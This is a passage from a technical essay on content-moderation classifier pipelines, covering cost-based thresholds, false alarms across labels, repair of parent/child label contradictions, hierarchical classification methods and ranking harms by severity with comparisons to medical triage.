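The harm done by a mistake depends on the action as well as the label. Showing a crisis line number to someone who doesn't need it is a small annoyance, so 0.02 may be a sensible threshold for that. Calling the police to someone's home because of a song lyric does real damage, which justifies a much higher threshold on the same score. If a pipeline uses the same threshold for every action on a label, that threshold will be too high for the mild actions or too low for the drastic ones.

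In the invented message, "harassment" scored 0.46 and counted as absent at a threshold of 0.5. It would count as present if the developer considered a miss only 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm and set the threshold accordingly. In this case, that would restore the missing parent of "harassment/threatening", but setting separate thresholds for parent and child can just as easily leave a child label without its parent.

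OpenAI's cutoffs don't seem to follow this reasoning, at least not obviously. The forum user's image was marked violent at 0.35, while the frame from the war film scored 0.38 for "violence/graphic" and wasn't marked. If both results came from the same version of the model, the more severe label had the higher cutoff. That makes sense if the aim is to avoid false alarms on a less reliable label, but not if missing graphic violence is the bigger worry.

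The formula depends on the scores being probabilities. OpenAI says it calibrated its scores, but calibration on one company's traffic may not carry over to another's. Suppose 10% of messages belonged to a category in the traffic the vendor used for calibration, but only 1% do on a developer's site, and that harmful and harmless messages each look the same in both places. At any given score, the odds that a message is harmful are then eleven times lower on the developer's site, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 8%. The area under the precision-recall curve doesn't measure calibration. It depends only on how the classifier ranks messages, so halving every score would leave it unchanged but make a threshold based on costs wrong.

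Very low thresholds are the hardest to check. If scores near 0.02 are calibrated, a reviewer who reads 1,000 messages with such scores should find about 20 that belong in the category. Far fewer would mean that the threshold is too low for the balance the developer wanted between missed harm and false alarms. Few small companies will want to read 1,000 messages for each label, but without some check of this kind, 0.02 is a guess, even if it came from a formula. The check also needs repeating when the vendor updates the model, because an update can shift the scores.

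### False alarms add up across labels

A classifier can have a high false-alarm rate even when each of its labels has a low one. Suppose OpenAI's classifier wrongly applies each of its thirteen labels to 1% of harmless messages, and the errors are independent. A harmless message would then avoid all thirteen labels with probability 0.99<sup>13</sup>, or about 0.88, so the classifier would flag about 12% of harmless messages.

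Markov and colleagues found nothing harmful in 96.57% of their random sample. If a service received a million messages a day with the same share of harmless ones, and wrongly flagged about 12% of those, it would flag about 118,000 harmless messages a day. Even if it also caught all 34,300 harmful messages, more than three-quarters of its flags would be false.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A message that wrongly triggers "hate/threatening" will often wrongly trigger "hate" too, and overlapping errors affect fewer messages. If child labels misfired only on messages where their parents also did, and the six parents were independent of one another, about 6% of messages would be wrongly flagged. The total can range from 1%, if all thirteen labels misfire on the same messages, to 13%, if no two labels misfire on the same message.

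Longer category lists raise the total. Under the same assumptions, it would be 21% for the 23 default categories of NVIDIA's safety guard. Long messages may also raise it. A participant in the forum thread about OpenAI's scores wrote that the service splits its input into chunks and keeps the highest score for each category. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this in its guide, but if it's true, each extra chunk gives every label another chance to be applied wrongly.

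With thirteen independent labels, keeping the total false-positive rate at 1% means each label can misfire on only about 0.08% of harmless messages. Raising all the thresholds to reach that rate would miss more real harm, and under the cost formula the thresholds for self-harm and threats should be lower, not higher. A developer can instead let fewer labels trigger action. A site for adult fiction might ignore "sexual" and "violence" and keep its low thresholds for "self-harm/intent" and "harassment/threatening".

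Mo and colleagues tried running fewer checks on each message. A first model selects which of five specialist classifiers should check a conversation, and selects none if the conversation seems clearly harmless. On familiar sources, this system distinguished safe from unsafe conversations with 89.2% accuracy, no better than the best single classifier they trained. On the two unfamiliar datasets, it reached 87.1%, compared with 84.8% for the best single classifier. If the first model wrongly sends a conversation to no specialist, the system labels it safe, and no later threshold can correct the error.

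## Repairing contradictions between parent and child labels

Some classifier errors can be detected from the labels alone. The invented message is labeled "harassment/threatening" but not "harassment", although OpenAI defines the first as harassment that also includes violence or serious harm. At least one of the two labels must be wrong. A pipeline can resolve the contradiction by adding the parent label or removing the child label, but removing the child label would erase the record of the threat to the former partner.

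### How a child appears without its parent

Markov and colleagues gave each of their eight labels its own small network, with a hidden layer of 256 units, on top of a shared language model. This design needed fewer parameters than one network with eight outputs, but it doesn't compare the score for "hate" with the score for "hate/threatening", so the two agree only to the extent that training makes them.

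Any classifier that treats its labels separately can also assign a label without its ancestors. Romero, Nakano and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchy exploitation to detect missing annotations on hierarchical multi-label classification*, note that this often happens when the relationships between labels are ignored. They predict the functions of rice genes, and biologists call the requirement that a label's ancestors come with it the true-path rule.

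Two old responses from OpenAI's service contain such a contradiction. The GitHub user luizmarcus (2023) posted one from version text-moderation-005. The other is an even older OpenAI sample that survives in a third-party copy of OpenAI's documentation. The current sample, in OpenAI's *Create moderation*, has no such contradiction.

| Version | Parent label | Child label |
|---|---|---|
| text-moderation-001 | hate: 0.227, absent | hate/threatening: 0.413, present |
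| text-moderation-005 | harassment: 0.298, absent | harassment/threatening: 0.631, present |
| omni-moderation (current) | harassment: 0.819, present | harassment/threatening: 0.805, present |

In the current sample, the parent scores higher than the child in all seven pairs. The sample is only one response, so the current model may still score a child higher than its parent on other messages.

The oldest sample also shows that the mistake can be the child label rather than the missing parent. Its input is "I want to kill them," and "them" could be anyone. Under OpenAI's current definition of hate, the classifier correctly omitted "hate" but wrongly included "hate/threatening". A contradiction proves that at least one of the two labels is wrong, but the scores alone don't show which.

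### Two kinds of violation

*Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2021) distinguishes two ways a classifier can break a hierarchy. A **logical violation** occurs when the classifier marks a child label present and its parent absent. A **hierarchy violation** occurs when it scores the child higher than the parent, whether or not either label counts as present.

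In the invented message, "harassment/threatening" scored 0.62 and "harassment" scored 0.46. This is a hierarchy violation because the child label scored higher than its parent. At a threshold of 0.5, it is also a logical violation because only the child label is present. "Self-harm/intent" scored 0.83 and "self-harm" scored 0.71, which is only a hierarchy violation because both labels are present.

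If the parent and child have the same threshold, a classifier without hierarchy violations can't produce logical violations, because the parent's score is always at least as high as the child's. Different thresholds make logical violations possible even when the scores are in the right order. For example, if the parent scores 0.45 with a threshold of 0.5 and the child scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.3, the classifier marks the child as present and the parent as absent.

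Setting thresholds by the harm each kind of error causes easily produces values like these, because a threat will usually get a lower threshold than an insult. Even a classifier with perfectly consistent scores will then produce incoherent label sets.

One remedy is to restrict the thresholds. Xu, Ayyagari and colleagues (2026), in *GHIML*, classify photographs of the seafloor using a hierarchy of organisms. They try thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99 for each label and choose those with the best F1, but never let a parent's threshold exceed that of any label below it. If *p* and *c* are the scores of the parent and child and *t<sub>p</sub>* and *t<sub>c</sub>* their thresholds, then a child that is present guarantees that

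*p* ≥ *c* ≥ *t<sub>c</sub>* ≥ *t<sub>p</sub>*,

so the parent is present as well. For a safety pipeline, this restriction is expensive. In the example above, the developer would have to raise the threshold for threats to 0.5 and miss more of them, or lower the threshold for harassment to 0.3 and flag many more harmless messages. It's simpler to keep both thresholds and correct the label set afterwards.

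### Raising the parent or lowering the child

There are two simple ways to correct scores that are in the wrong order. The pipeline can raise the parent's score to the maximum of the two, or lower the child's score to the minimum. On the invented message, with every threshold at 0.5, they give these results:

| Label | Original score | Parent raised | Child lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| harassment | 0.46, absent | 0.62, present | 0.46, absent |
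| harassment/threatening | 0.62, present | 0.62, present | 0.46, absent |
| violence | 0.58, present | 0.58, present | 0.58, present |
| self-harm | 0.71, present | 0.83, present | 0.71, present |
| self-harm/intent | 0.83, present | 0.83, present | 0.71, present |

Both repairs produce coherent label sets, but only the first keeps the threat label. After the second, the message looks like violent content from someone at risk of self-harm, and rules about threats can't run.

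One argument for lowering the child is that the parent is usually the more reliable label, so when the two disagree, the child is more likely to be wrong. In OpenAI's tests, the gap in reliability was widest for this pair. Lowering the child would also have corrected the "I want to kill them" sample, whereas raising the parent would have made both labels wrong.

For threats and child safety, raising the parent label is the better default because it does less damage than lowering the child label when the repair is wrong. Raising the parent can only add labels, and with equal thresholds it adds one only where a child label is already present, so it never flags a message that was previously unflagged. A false threat alarm that would have gone to a reviewer still does, and the only added effect is whatever the pipeline does about ordinary harassment. Lowering the child label removes the more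 serious finding, and if that was the only label present, the message goes through as harmless.

Averaging the two scores can erase a threat when the threshold is 0.5. It keeps the threat in the invented message, where both labels get 0.54, but would erase it for the scores that luizmarcus posted, which average 0.46.

A pipeline can use different repairs for different actions. It could use the maximum of the parent and child scores to decide whether to send a message to a reviewer, so that a high child score alone is enough. To decide whether to suspend an account automatically, it could use the minimum, so that both scores must be high.

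Raising scores also fails to fix the example with unequal thresholds, because the maximum of 0.45 and 0.40 is still below the parent's threshold of 0.5. In that case, the pipeline has to change the labels directly, marking the parent present whenever the child is, regardless of the parent's score.

### Names that imply a false hierarchy

Every repair of this kind relies on the child label implying the parent. A program that infers the hierarchy by splitting label names at the slash will apply this rule to all seven of OpenAI's pairs, but the definitions support it for only some of them.

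| Child label | Does it imply its parent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| harassment/threatening, hate/threatening, sexual/minors, violence/graphic | yes | the definition takes the parent's content and adds a condition |
| illicit/violent | unclear | OpenAI's documents disagree |
| self-harm/instructions | not always | bare directions may not promote, encourage or depict self-harm |
| self-harm/intent | no | people can say what they plan to do without promoting, encouraging or depicting it |

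OpenAI's developer guide describes "illicit/violent" as "illicit" content that also refers to violence or procuring a weapon, which would make it a true subset of "illicit". But OpenAI's field-by-field reference defines the label more loosely and includes advice on buying a weapon legally.

The 2022 categories didn't have this problem. Markov and colleagues arranged most of them as scales of severity. Sexual content, for example, ran from S0 for acceptable material such as sex education to S3 for content involving minors, so anything at S3 was sexual content by definition. Self-harm had no subcategories then, and "illicit" wasn't on the list, so all three doubtful pairs were added later.

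Suppose someone writes, "I'm going to kill myself tonight," and the classifier gives "self-harm/intent" 0.90 and "self-harm" 0.30. Both scores may be right under OpenAI's definitions. Lowering the child score to 0.30 would remove the reason to offer crisis help. Raising the parent score to 0.90 would keep that reason, but would also mark the message as content that promotes or depicts self-harm. On a site that deletes such content, the pipeline could then delete the suicidal person's message.

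The opposite mistake is possible with lists that have no slashes. NVIDIA's "Sexual" and "Sexual (minor)", for example, look like parent and child. If a vendor means two such categories as alternatives, a reply that names only the second is complete and needs no repair.

A safer approach is to write out the implications by hand after reading the definitions. To test a pair, the developer can try to think of a message that fits the child but not the parent. If there is one, the pair doesn't belong on the list. For OpenAI's labels, a cautious version would be:

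```
implies = {
    "harassment/threatening": "harassment",
    "hate/threatening":       "hate",
    "sexual/minors":          "sexual",
    "violence/graphic":       "violence"
}

function repair(labels):
    for each (child, parent) in implies:
        if labels[child].present is true
           and labels[parent].present is not true:
            labels[parent].present = true
            labels[parent].inferred_from = child
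            log the message's ID and both original scores
    return labels
```

The function changes no scores, so it works with any thresholds. It also restores a parent label that the service never checked, for example because the developer requested only some categories. A program that treated the missing score as 0 and lowered the child's score to match would remove a threat label because of its own settings.

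The "inferred_from" field lets developers write later rules that treat an inferred parent label more cautiously than one the classifier assigned. A site might automatically hide a message labeled "harassment" but leave it visible for the reviewer if the label is only inferred. The log is also useful because every entry is a message where the classifier made at least one mistake or the developer misread a definition.

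For the invented message, the function adds "harassment" and leaves the two self-harm labels unchanged. The order of the rules still determines whether the pipeline acts on all five labels.

### Building the hierarchy into the classifier

A company that trains its own classifier can prevent contradictions instead of repairing them. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, introduced a method called C-HMCNN, which includes the maximum in the network during training. Its final score for a label is

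*score*(*A*) = max of *h*(*B*) over *A* and every label *B* below it,

where *h*(*B*) is the network's initial score for *B*. A parent's score can therefore never be lower than a child's, and with a single threshold the label set is always coherent.

Training with the maximum in place can give the network another way to recognize a parent label. One harassment detector works well if threats and insults use similar language, but if their language is very different, it's easier to detect each separately and count either as harassment. Nobody knows in advance which case applies, but C-HMCNN can learn to use the child's score for the parent where that helps.

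Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz tested this on points in a square. Points in a small rectangle belonged to the child, and points in either the small rectangle or a larger one belonged to the parent. A network that scored the parent directly did well when the small rectangle lay inside the large one and badly when they were apart. A network that scored the child and the rest of the parent separately showed the opposite pattern. C-HMCNN did well in every position they tried. For points in the small rectangle, it used the child's score as the parent's score 0% of the time when the rectangles were nested, 100% when they were apart, and 85% when they partly overlapped.

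The maximum creates a problem for ordinary training. A network learns by reducing a **loss**, a number that measures how far its scores are from the correct labels. Suppose a message is an insult but not a threat, and the network initially gives "harassment" *p* = 0.1 and "harassment/threatening" *c* = 0.3. The maximum raises the harassment score to 0.3. The standard loss is then

−ln(1 − *c*) − ln(*c*).

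The first term penalizes the false threat, and the second rewards a high harassment score, which at this point comes from *c*. The slope of the loss with respect to *c* is 1/0.7 − 1/0.3, or about −1.9. Raising *c* therefore reduces the loss, so training increases the score for a threat that doesn't exist. The slope with respect to *p* is zero, so *p* doesn't change, although it should rise.

The adjusted loss fixes this by letting a child contribute to a correct parent only if the child is correct too. In the example it becomes

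−ln(1 − *c*) − ln(*p*).

The adjusted loss has a slope of about 1.4 with respect to *c* and −10 with respect to *p*, so training now lowers the threat score and raises the harassment score. The adjustment matters more in deep hierarchies. With the standard loss, when a false child score exceeds the scores of all its *n* correct ancestors, training lowers it only if it is above *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.5 for one ancestor and about 0.91 for ten.

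C-HMCNN had the best area under the precision-recall curve on 17 of 20 standard datasets. Its average rank was 1.25, compared with 1.90 for the next-best method. Sixteen of the datasets concern gene functions, two contain medical images and one contains images of algae. The only text dataset consists of Enron emails, and C-HMCNN scored 0.756 on it, compared with 0.724 for the runner-up. None of the datasets is for detecting harmful content.

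In a further comparison on eight of the gene datasets, a network that lowered child scores after training averaged 0.225. Training with the maximum but the standard loss gave 0.237, and adding the adjusted loss gave 0.241, so most of the gain came from the maximum. The comparison didn't include applying the maximum to finished scores, so it doesn't show how much a developer would gain by doing this to a vendor's scores. In their 2021 paper, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz argue that changing the constraint makes no sense without also changing how the network trains. A customer of OpenAI's service can't retrain it, so the simple repair is the only one available.

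Xu and colleagues call the method the predominant framework for classifiers whose predictions must fit a hierarchy, and they use it in all the models they compare on seafloor images. Adopting it for harm labels would add little complexity, because the number of parameters doesn't grow with the number of levels and standard software can compute all the maxima at once.

The 2021 paper extends the method to rules with exceptions, such as "if a scan shows the abdomen but neither its middle nor its upper part, it shows the lower part." The extended method finds the smallest set of labels that includes the original ones and satisfies every rule. Finding this set takes time proportional to the number of rules, if no label depends, even indirectly, on its own absence.

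A rule that depends on a label being absent is risky if that label can be missing even when it applies. For example, a developer might infer "adult sexual content" when "sexual" is present and "sexual/minors" is absent. Because OpenAI doesn't check images for "sexual/minors", this rule would label every sexual image sent without text as adult, including images of children. Such a rule should run only if the service checked for the label that has to be absent.

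### Checking the parent first

**Top-down classification** also guarantees that a child label never appears without its parent. It checks for the parent first, and checks for the children only if the parent is present. *Probabilistic Modeling of Progressive Filtering* (2016) describes a version in which each category has its own classifier, which passes an item down only if it accepts the item.

The drawback is **blocking**, in which the parent's classifier wrongly rejects an item and the classifiers below it never run. In the invented message, "harassment" scored 0.46, so a top-down system would stop there and never calculate the 0.62 for "harassment/threatening". With equal thresholds, this produces the same labels as lowering the child's score, because in both cases a child counts only if its parent does too. But a pipeline that lowers scores can keep the originals and use them to find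 the mistake later, whereas a top-down system has no child score to keep.

Letting the system stop at a general category instead of continuing to the most specific one doesn't eliminate blocking. As *A Route Confidence Evaluation Method for Reliable Hierarchical Text Categorization* (2012) points out, the system may stop because of a false negative. The result looks the same as when the system correctly decides that no child label applies.

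An error at the top of a hierarchy can make every label below it wrong. *HCRE* (2026) uses a language model to identify the relation between two things mentioned in different documents, choosing from general to specific relations over four levels. Because the system picks one branch at each level, it typically fails by taking the wrong branch rather than by stopping, but either error prevents it from reaching the right answer.

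| Outcome | Without a verification step | With a verification step |
|---|---|---|
| wrong at level 1 | 65.4% | 27.3% |
| correct at level 1 | 34.6% | 72.7% |
| correct at level 4 | 28.1% | 55.2% |

Without verification, almost two-thirds of the answers were wrong at the first level, and accuracy fell only another 6.6 percentage points over the next three levels. Verifying the predictions nearly doubled the share of answers that were correct at the end. The task is very different from content moderation, but the results suggest that extra effort helps most at the parent level.

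In *Blocking reduction strategies in hierarchical text classification*, Lim, Sun and colleagues (2004) tested three less demanding remedies on Reuters news articles. One lowers the thresholds of the higher categories, another combines scores from different levels, and the third, restricted voting, gives rejected articles a second route to the lower categories. All three reduced blocking and improved accuracy, and restricted voting worked best.

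Naik and Rangwala (2017), in *Inconsistent Node Flattening for Improving Top-down Hierarchical Classification*, attribute many of the errors to the hierarchy. Experts draw up categories somewhat arbitrarily, and some of the general ones don't fit the data. Removing those and attaching their children to the level above improved performance on several image and text datasets. "Self-harm" would be a natural candidate for removal, since a statement of suicidal intent need not count as "self-harm". A top-down system should therefore check for "self-harm/intent" directly.

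Top-down classification saves work, which is the reason to accept any blocking. Fagni and Sebastiani, in *On the Selection of Negative Examples for Hierarchical Text Categorization*, report that hierarchical methods had matched or beaten the accuracy of methods that ignore the hierarchy, while taking exponentially less time. OpenAI's service returns all thirteen scores in one request, so a developer whose rules check child labels only when the parent is flagged gets blocking without saving any work.

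The calculation changes if a pipeline makes a separate language model call for each label. For a million messages, checking all thirteen labels takes 13 million calls. Checking the six parents first takes 6 million, and if each parent passes 1% of messages to its children, the seven children add only 70,000. That cuts the number of calls by more than half. But if 300 of the messages contain threats and the parent's classifier misses 10% of those, 30 threats never reach the child's check.

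The pipeline can keep most of that saving by using a lower threshold for checking the children than for acting on the parent. If it now passes on 5% of messages for each parent, the children need 350,000 calls instead of 70,000, and the total is still about half of 13 million. If the lower threshold is 0.3, the invented message would be checked for threats even though "harassment" counts as absent. The extra 280,000 calls are probably worth it when a missed case could mean a death.

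### Hierarchies with hundreds of labels

Some safety classifiers use much deeper hierarchies than OpenAI's. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) describes a family of small classifiers trained on 996 labels in three levels: 16 general categories, 126 narrower ones, and 854 specific ones. For example, "AI system security and reliability" contains a category for instructions hidden in outside content, which has separate labels for web pages, emails and calendar entries.

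With so many labels, checking from the top down becomes much more attractive. A system that checks the 16 general categories and then follows one branch of average size needs about 31 checks instead of 996. But it also has more points where a miss can keep a message from reaching the right label. If each of three levels catches 90% of the relevant messages that reach it, only 73% of relevant messages get the right label at the bottom.

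Raising a general category's score to the maximum of its own score and those of all the labels below it causes more false alarms the more finely the category is divided. In Opir's list, "biological, medical and environmental harm" has 199 labels below it, and "violence and physical harm" has 35. If each label wrongly appeared on 0.1% of harmless messages and the errors were independent, the first category would appear on about 18% of harmless messages after the repair, and the second on about 3.5%. Overlapping errors would lower both figures, but the more finely divided category would still tend to do worse. C-HMCNN reduces this effect because its loss penalizes a false parent score even when the score comes from a child. A developer who repairs someone else's scores would need stricter thresholds for the specific labels.

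Opir's list also includes a general category for safe content, with labels such as counterspeech and defensive cybersecurity. Stepanov and Smechov included these labels so that the classifier could learn from harmless texts on sensitive subjects. A pipeline that flags any message with a label would flag these texts too, unless it ignores the labels in this category.

If a classifier marks a message as both a threat and counterspeech, raising the parent or lowering the child won't help, because the two labels belong to different branches. Both labels may be right, since someone can condemn a violent post and then threaten the person who wrote it. A pipeline therefore shouldn't let the harmless label cancel the harmful one.

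## Ranking harms by severity

After the repair, the invented message has five labels: "self-harm/intent", "self-harm", "harassment/threatening", "violence" and an inferred "harassment". To respond to the most serious one first, the pipeline needs a **severity order**, a ranking that determines which finding takes precedence. OpenAI's service doesn't supply one. Sorting the labels by score doesn't reliably produce one either, because the label with the highest score is often not the most serious.

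### Confidence, gravity, urgency and intensity

"Severity" can refer to several quantities, and they don't rise and fall together.

| Quantity | What it measures | A message where it is high |
|---|---|---|
| confidence | how likely it is that the label applies | a film review that obviously describes a fight |
| gravity | how bad the harm is, if the label is right | a confession to a killing 20 years ago |
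| urgency | how much a delay would cost | a suicide plan for tonight |
| intensity | how extreme the message is for its category | a very gory short story |

Emergency medicine has a similar distinction. The Australian Department of Health and Aged Care's *Emergency Triage Education Kit* (2024), a training manual for nurses, defines urgency as how quickly a patient needs to be seen, and severity as how badly the patient's body is impaired. It notes that a patient can have low urgency and high severity.

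Ranking by intensity can put less urgent content above more urgent content. In the 2022 categories that Markov and colleagues described, threats and support for violence were at level V1 and extremely graphic violence was at the higher level, V2. A gory short story would therefore rank above a plainly worded death threat.

Google returns separate numbers for confidence and severity. Google's *Safety and content filters* includes this sample result for a reply from one of its Gemini models:

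| Category | Probability score | Severity score |
|---|---|---|
| dangerous content | 0.954 | 0.434 |
| sexually explicit | 0.229 | 0.091 |
| harassment | 0.111 | 0.190 |
| hate speech | 0.110 | 0.285 |

Dangerous content comes first on both measures, but the other three categories are in exactly opposite orders. (Google classes all three of those probabilities as negligible, so the order wouldn't matter much for this reply.)

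By default, Google Cloud's API blocks a reply if either its probability score or its severity score reaches the developer's threshold, while the web console uses only probability. Google's *Safety settings*, which covers the separate Gemini API, also describes blocking by probability alone. It contrasts "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up." The first may be more likely to count as unsafe, but many people would consider the second more severe. A developer who moves an application between the two services could get different results from settings with the same names.

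Sorting by score happens to put a sensible label first for the invented message, but a small change to the message undoes that. In the variant below, the man also describes a fight he had last year, which raises the "violence" score, and he is vaguer about his plan to kill himself.

| Label | Original score | Score in the variant | Is someone in danger now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| self-harm/intent | 0.83 | 0.64 | yes |
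| self-harm | 0.71 | 0.71 | not from this label alone |
| harassment/threatening | 0.62 | 0.62 | yes |
| violence | 0.58 | 0.90 | not from this label alone |
| harassment (inferred) | 0.46 | 0.46 | not from this label alone |

The variant's labels, from highest score to lowest, are "violence", "self-harm", "self-harm/intent", "harassment/threatening" and "harassment". The two most urgent, "self-harm/intent" and "harassment/threatening", rank only third and fourth. The man and his former partner are in as much danger as before, but a pipeline that acts on the highest score would now treat the message as a description of a fight.

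Sorting harm labels by classifier score tends to put the vaguest labels first, and better classifiers wouldn't fix this. Every threat that counts as "harassment/threatening" also counts as "harassment", so the probability of the child label can't exceed that of its parent. If the scores are accurate probabilities, a child label will never rank above a parent that it implies.

Confidence scores are still useful for deciding which labels count as present. A developer can set each label's threshold by how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and then needs the severity order only for the labels that pass. But a very low threshold for an urgent label can fill the top of a reviewer's queue with false alarms. Nurses face the same problem, and the Department of Health and Aged Care warns that giving one patient too urgent a category puts the others waiting at risk. Sorting by score within each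 severity rank helps, because reviewers then start with the messages most likely to be about suicide.

### How triage nurses rank several findings

Patients often arrive at an emergency department with more than one problem, and a nurse has a few minutes to decide how long each patient can wait. The Australasian College for Emergency Medicine's *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Australasian Triage Scale in Emergency Departments* (2023) divide patients into five categories. The examples below are from the scale's entries on behavior and mental health.

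| Category | Longest wait | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | severe behavioral disorder with an immediate threat of dangerous violence |
| 2 | 10 minutes | immediate threat to self or others |
| 3 | 30 minutes | very distressed and at risk of self-harm; potentially aggressive |
| 4 | 60 minutes | no immediate risk to self or others |
| 5 | 120 minutes | long-standing symptoms in a known patient |

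The most urgent feature the nurse identifies determines the category. Minor complaints don't lower it, so a patient with a heart attack and a sprained wrist waits no longer than one with only the heart attack. If a patient has both physical and behavioral problems, the nurse assigns the most urgent category appropriate for the combination. This matters when someone who has taken an overdose is also shouting at staff, because the shouting could easily distract from the overdose.

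The guidelines also require a response that matches the urgency of the feature. A pipeline that correctly ranks a suicide plan as the most urgent feature still fails this requirement if it only blocks the message.

The guidelines advise caution in cases of doubt, which for a nurse generally means choosing the more urgent category. It's less clear what caution means for a pipeline, because a stronger action may also do harm. For example, moving a message that might be suicidal up the queue is cautious, but sending the police to the writer's home may not be.

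The Manchester Triage System reaches a similar result by a different method. According to its hospital manual, *Emergency Triage*, the nurse first chooses the patient's main complaint from a list of 50, which includes "assault" and "self-harm". Each complaint has a flow chart of questions, arranged from most to least urgent. The nurse works down the chart, and the first "yes" determines the priority.

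A patient with several complaints could fit several charts, so the manual makes the charts agree. Someone who feels unwell and has a headache and a stiff neck gets the same priority from the chart for any of the three. Signs such as severe pain appear in many charts and always lead to the same priority. A severity order for harm labels should likewise give the same content the same priority under any label that fits it. A credible threat to kill someone is equally urgent whether the classifier labels it "harassment/threatening" or "hate/threatening".

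Many of the Manchester charts also have a "risk limit", the lowest priority that a nurse can assign before completing all the necessary observations. A pipeline could similarly limit how low an item can be ranked before all its checks have run. OpenAI's service can label an image "sexual" but can't check it for "sexual/minors", so the image shouldn't get the lowest rank until a dedicated classifier has checked it for children.

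Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) gives four steps, which the nurse must take in order:

| Step | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention? | if yes, level 1 |
| B | Is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused, or is there severe pain or distress? | if yes, level 2 |
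| C | How many types of resource, such as lab tests or imaging, will the patient need? | none: level 5; one: level 4; more: level 3 |
| D | Are the vital signs outside safe limits? | if yes, consider a more urgent level |

The questions are about the whole patient, so the nurse doesn't have to rank the complaints. A suicidal patient with a sprained ankle reaches level 2 at step B, whatever the ankle needs. For stable patients, though, the resources needed for separate complaints can add up. An ankle that needs only an X-ray leads to level 4, but an unrelated problem that needs a blood test brings the total to two resources and the level to 3. Early warning scores, which hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse, add up findings more generally.

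The handbook lists "actively suicidal or homicidal" patients together at level 2, and the Australasian scale puts immediate threats to self and to others on the same line of category 2. Neither ranks the man's danger to himself above or below the danger to his former partner.

### Where the comparison with triage breaks down

Triage determines how soon a patient gets a full examination. The Australasian assessment should take two to five minutes and isn't meant to produce a diagnosis. If the nurse overlooks a second problem, a doctor may still find it later. In a pipeline, nobody may ever read a blocked message, so if it contains a threat ranked below a suicide plan, the threat could go unnoticed. It is therefore much safer to use the most urgent finding to set a message's place in a queue than to let it determine the only response.

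Triage scales also have stronger evidence behind them than harm rankings. The Department of Health and Aged Care states that studies have shown the Australasian scale to be a valid measure of urgency, and the Emergency Nurses Association writes that research over the last 20 years has validated its own index. Hospitals can compare a nurse's decision with what happened to the patient, but a company that blocks a threatening message rarely learns whether the sender would have carried out the threat. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, a dataset for training image and text classifiers, acknowledge that policy, culture and moral assumptions shape judgments about safety.

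Medical triage scales don't rest on research alone. The Australasian guidelines rely on expert consensus where research is lacking. In a telephone triage manual also titled *Emergency Triage*, Marsden, Newton and colleagues (2016) write that politics influences target waiting times as much as medicine does, especially for less urgent patients. But the evidence for these scales concerns medical urgency, so it doesn't carry over to ranking hate speech against pornography.

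Telephone triage is a closer comparison than triage at a hospital desk, because the nurse can't see or examine the caller. Marsden and colleagues consider it inherently riskier for that reason. But the nurse can still ask what the caller means, while most classifiers have to judge the text as it stands.

Triage also mostly compares harms to patients, while the labels on one message can concern different people: the writer, someone he threatens, a group he insults, or a stranger who sees a gory picture. Ranking those harms involves deciding whose interests come first, and no medical scale was designed for that.

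### What severity levels in classifiers measure

Some classifiers, such as Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, return a severity level for each category, and these levels appear to rank the harms. Microsoft's *Harm categories in Azure AI Content Safety* explains that Azure's short scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6 merges neighboring levels of the full scale. For example, 4 and 5 both become 4. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* calls level 4 "medium" and level 6 "high".

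To use these levels for ranking across categories, a developer would need a 4 in one category to be about as serious as a 4 in another. Microsoft publishes an example for each level, which makes this easy to check. These are its four examples of medium severity in text:

| Category | Example at medium severity |
|---|---|
| hate | a claim that nobody should hire old people |
| sexual | a remark that a couple climaxed at the same time |
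| violence | advice to kill a stranger in another city to avoid getting caught |
| self-harm | an insult that tells someone to kill himself |

Few people would want a pipeline to give the remark about sex the same priority as the advice on murder. The problem is worse at the lower levels. Microsoft's example of low severity for self-harm is a plea for advice from someone who has had thoughts of self-harm since a friend's suicide. A pipeline that sorted by level would rank this plea below the remark about sex.

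The rating makes sense because Microsoft's severity level is meant to reflect the consequences of showing the content, not how much the writer needs help. Showing readers a plea for help does them little harm.

The highest severity level does not always isolate the most serious content. In the sexual category, it covers both solicitation of paid sex and the sexual abuse of children. A developer can account for differences in severity by ranking each combination of category and level separately. With four categories and three levels above "safe", that takes twelve entries, though the combination of "sexual" and "high" would still need a further check for content involving children.

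Even the threshold names are confusing. Microsoft describes "low" as the least restrictive setting in its guide to the levels, but as the strictest in *Enum "AOAI Policy Harms Severity"*. The second description fits the behavior, because a low threshold flags all content of low severity and above. A developer who believed the first description and chose "high" for safety would catch only the most severe content.

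Other graded outputs mainly reflect uncertainty rather than severity. Qwen3Guard, a text classifier from Alibaba, has a middle class between safe and unsafe, but this class does not measure moderate harm. Wang and colleagues tested the classifier with a strict reading, which counts the middle class as unsafe, and a loose one, which counts it as safe. On the dataset OpenAI released with its 2022 paper, the loose reading had an F1 of 80.8% and the strict one 68.2%. On the SafeRLHF dataset, the strict reading did better, with 69.9% to the loose reading's 64.3%. The right reading therefore depends on the policy the developer wants to enforce.

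SafeAtlas-VL has five levels for users' requests and chatbots' replies, from "safe core" to "unsafe core". The levels are based on the verdicts of three existing classifiers. Qwen3Guard has three possible verdicts and the other two classifiers have two each, which makes 12 combinations. Wang and colleagues grouped these into the five levels by how often items with each combination turned out to be unsafe. Only items on which all three classifiers agree can reach the top or bottom level.

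The levels therefore measure agreement more than severity. An obvious but minor violation can reach the top level, while an ambiguous message about a planned attack may end up in the middle. Agreement and severity are still related. When people compared pairs of items from different levels, they judged the higher-level item riskier in 71% of pairs and called 18% ties. When the items were two or more levels apart, they chose the higher-level one in 80% of pairs.

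Wang and colleagues also used this dataset to train a classifier that returns a risk score from 0 to 100. When two scores differed by less than five points, their order matched people's judgments only 34% of the time. When they differed by at least 50 points, it matched 97% of the time. A pipeline that uses such scores should treat small differences as ties.

### Harms that can't go in a single order

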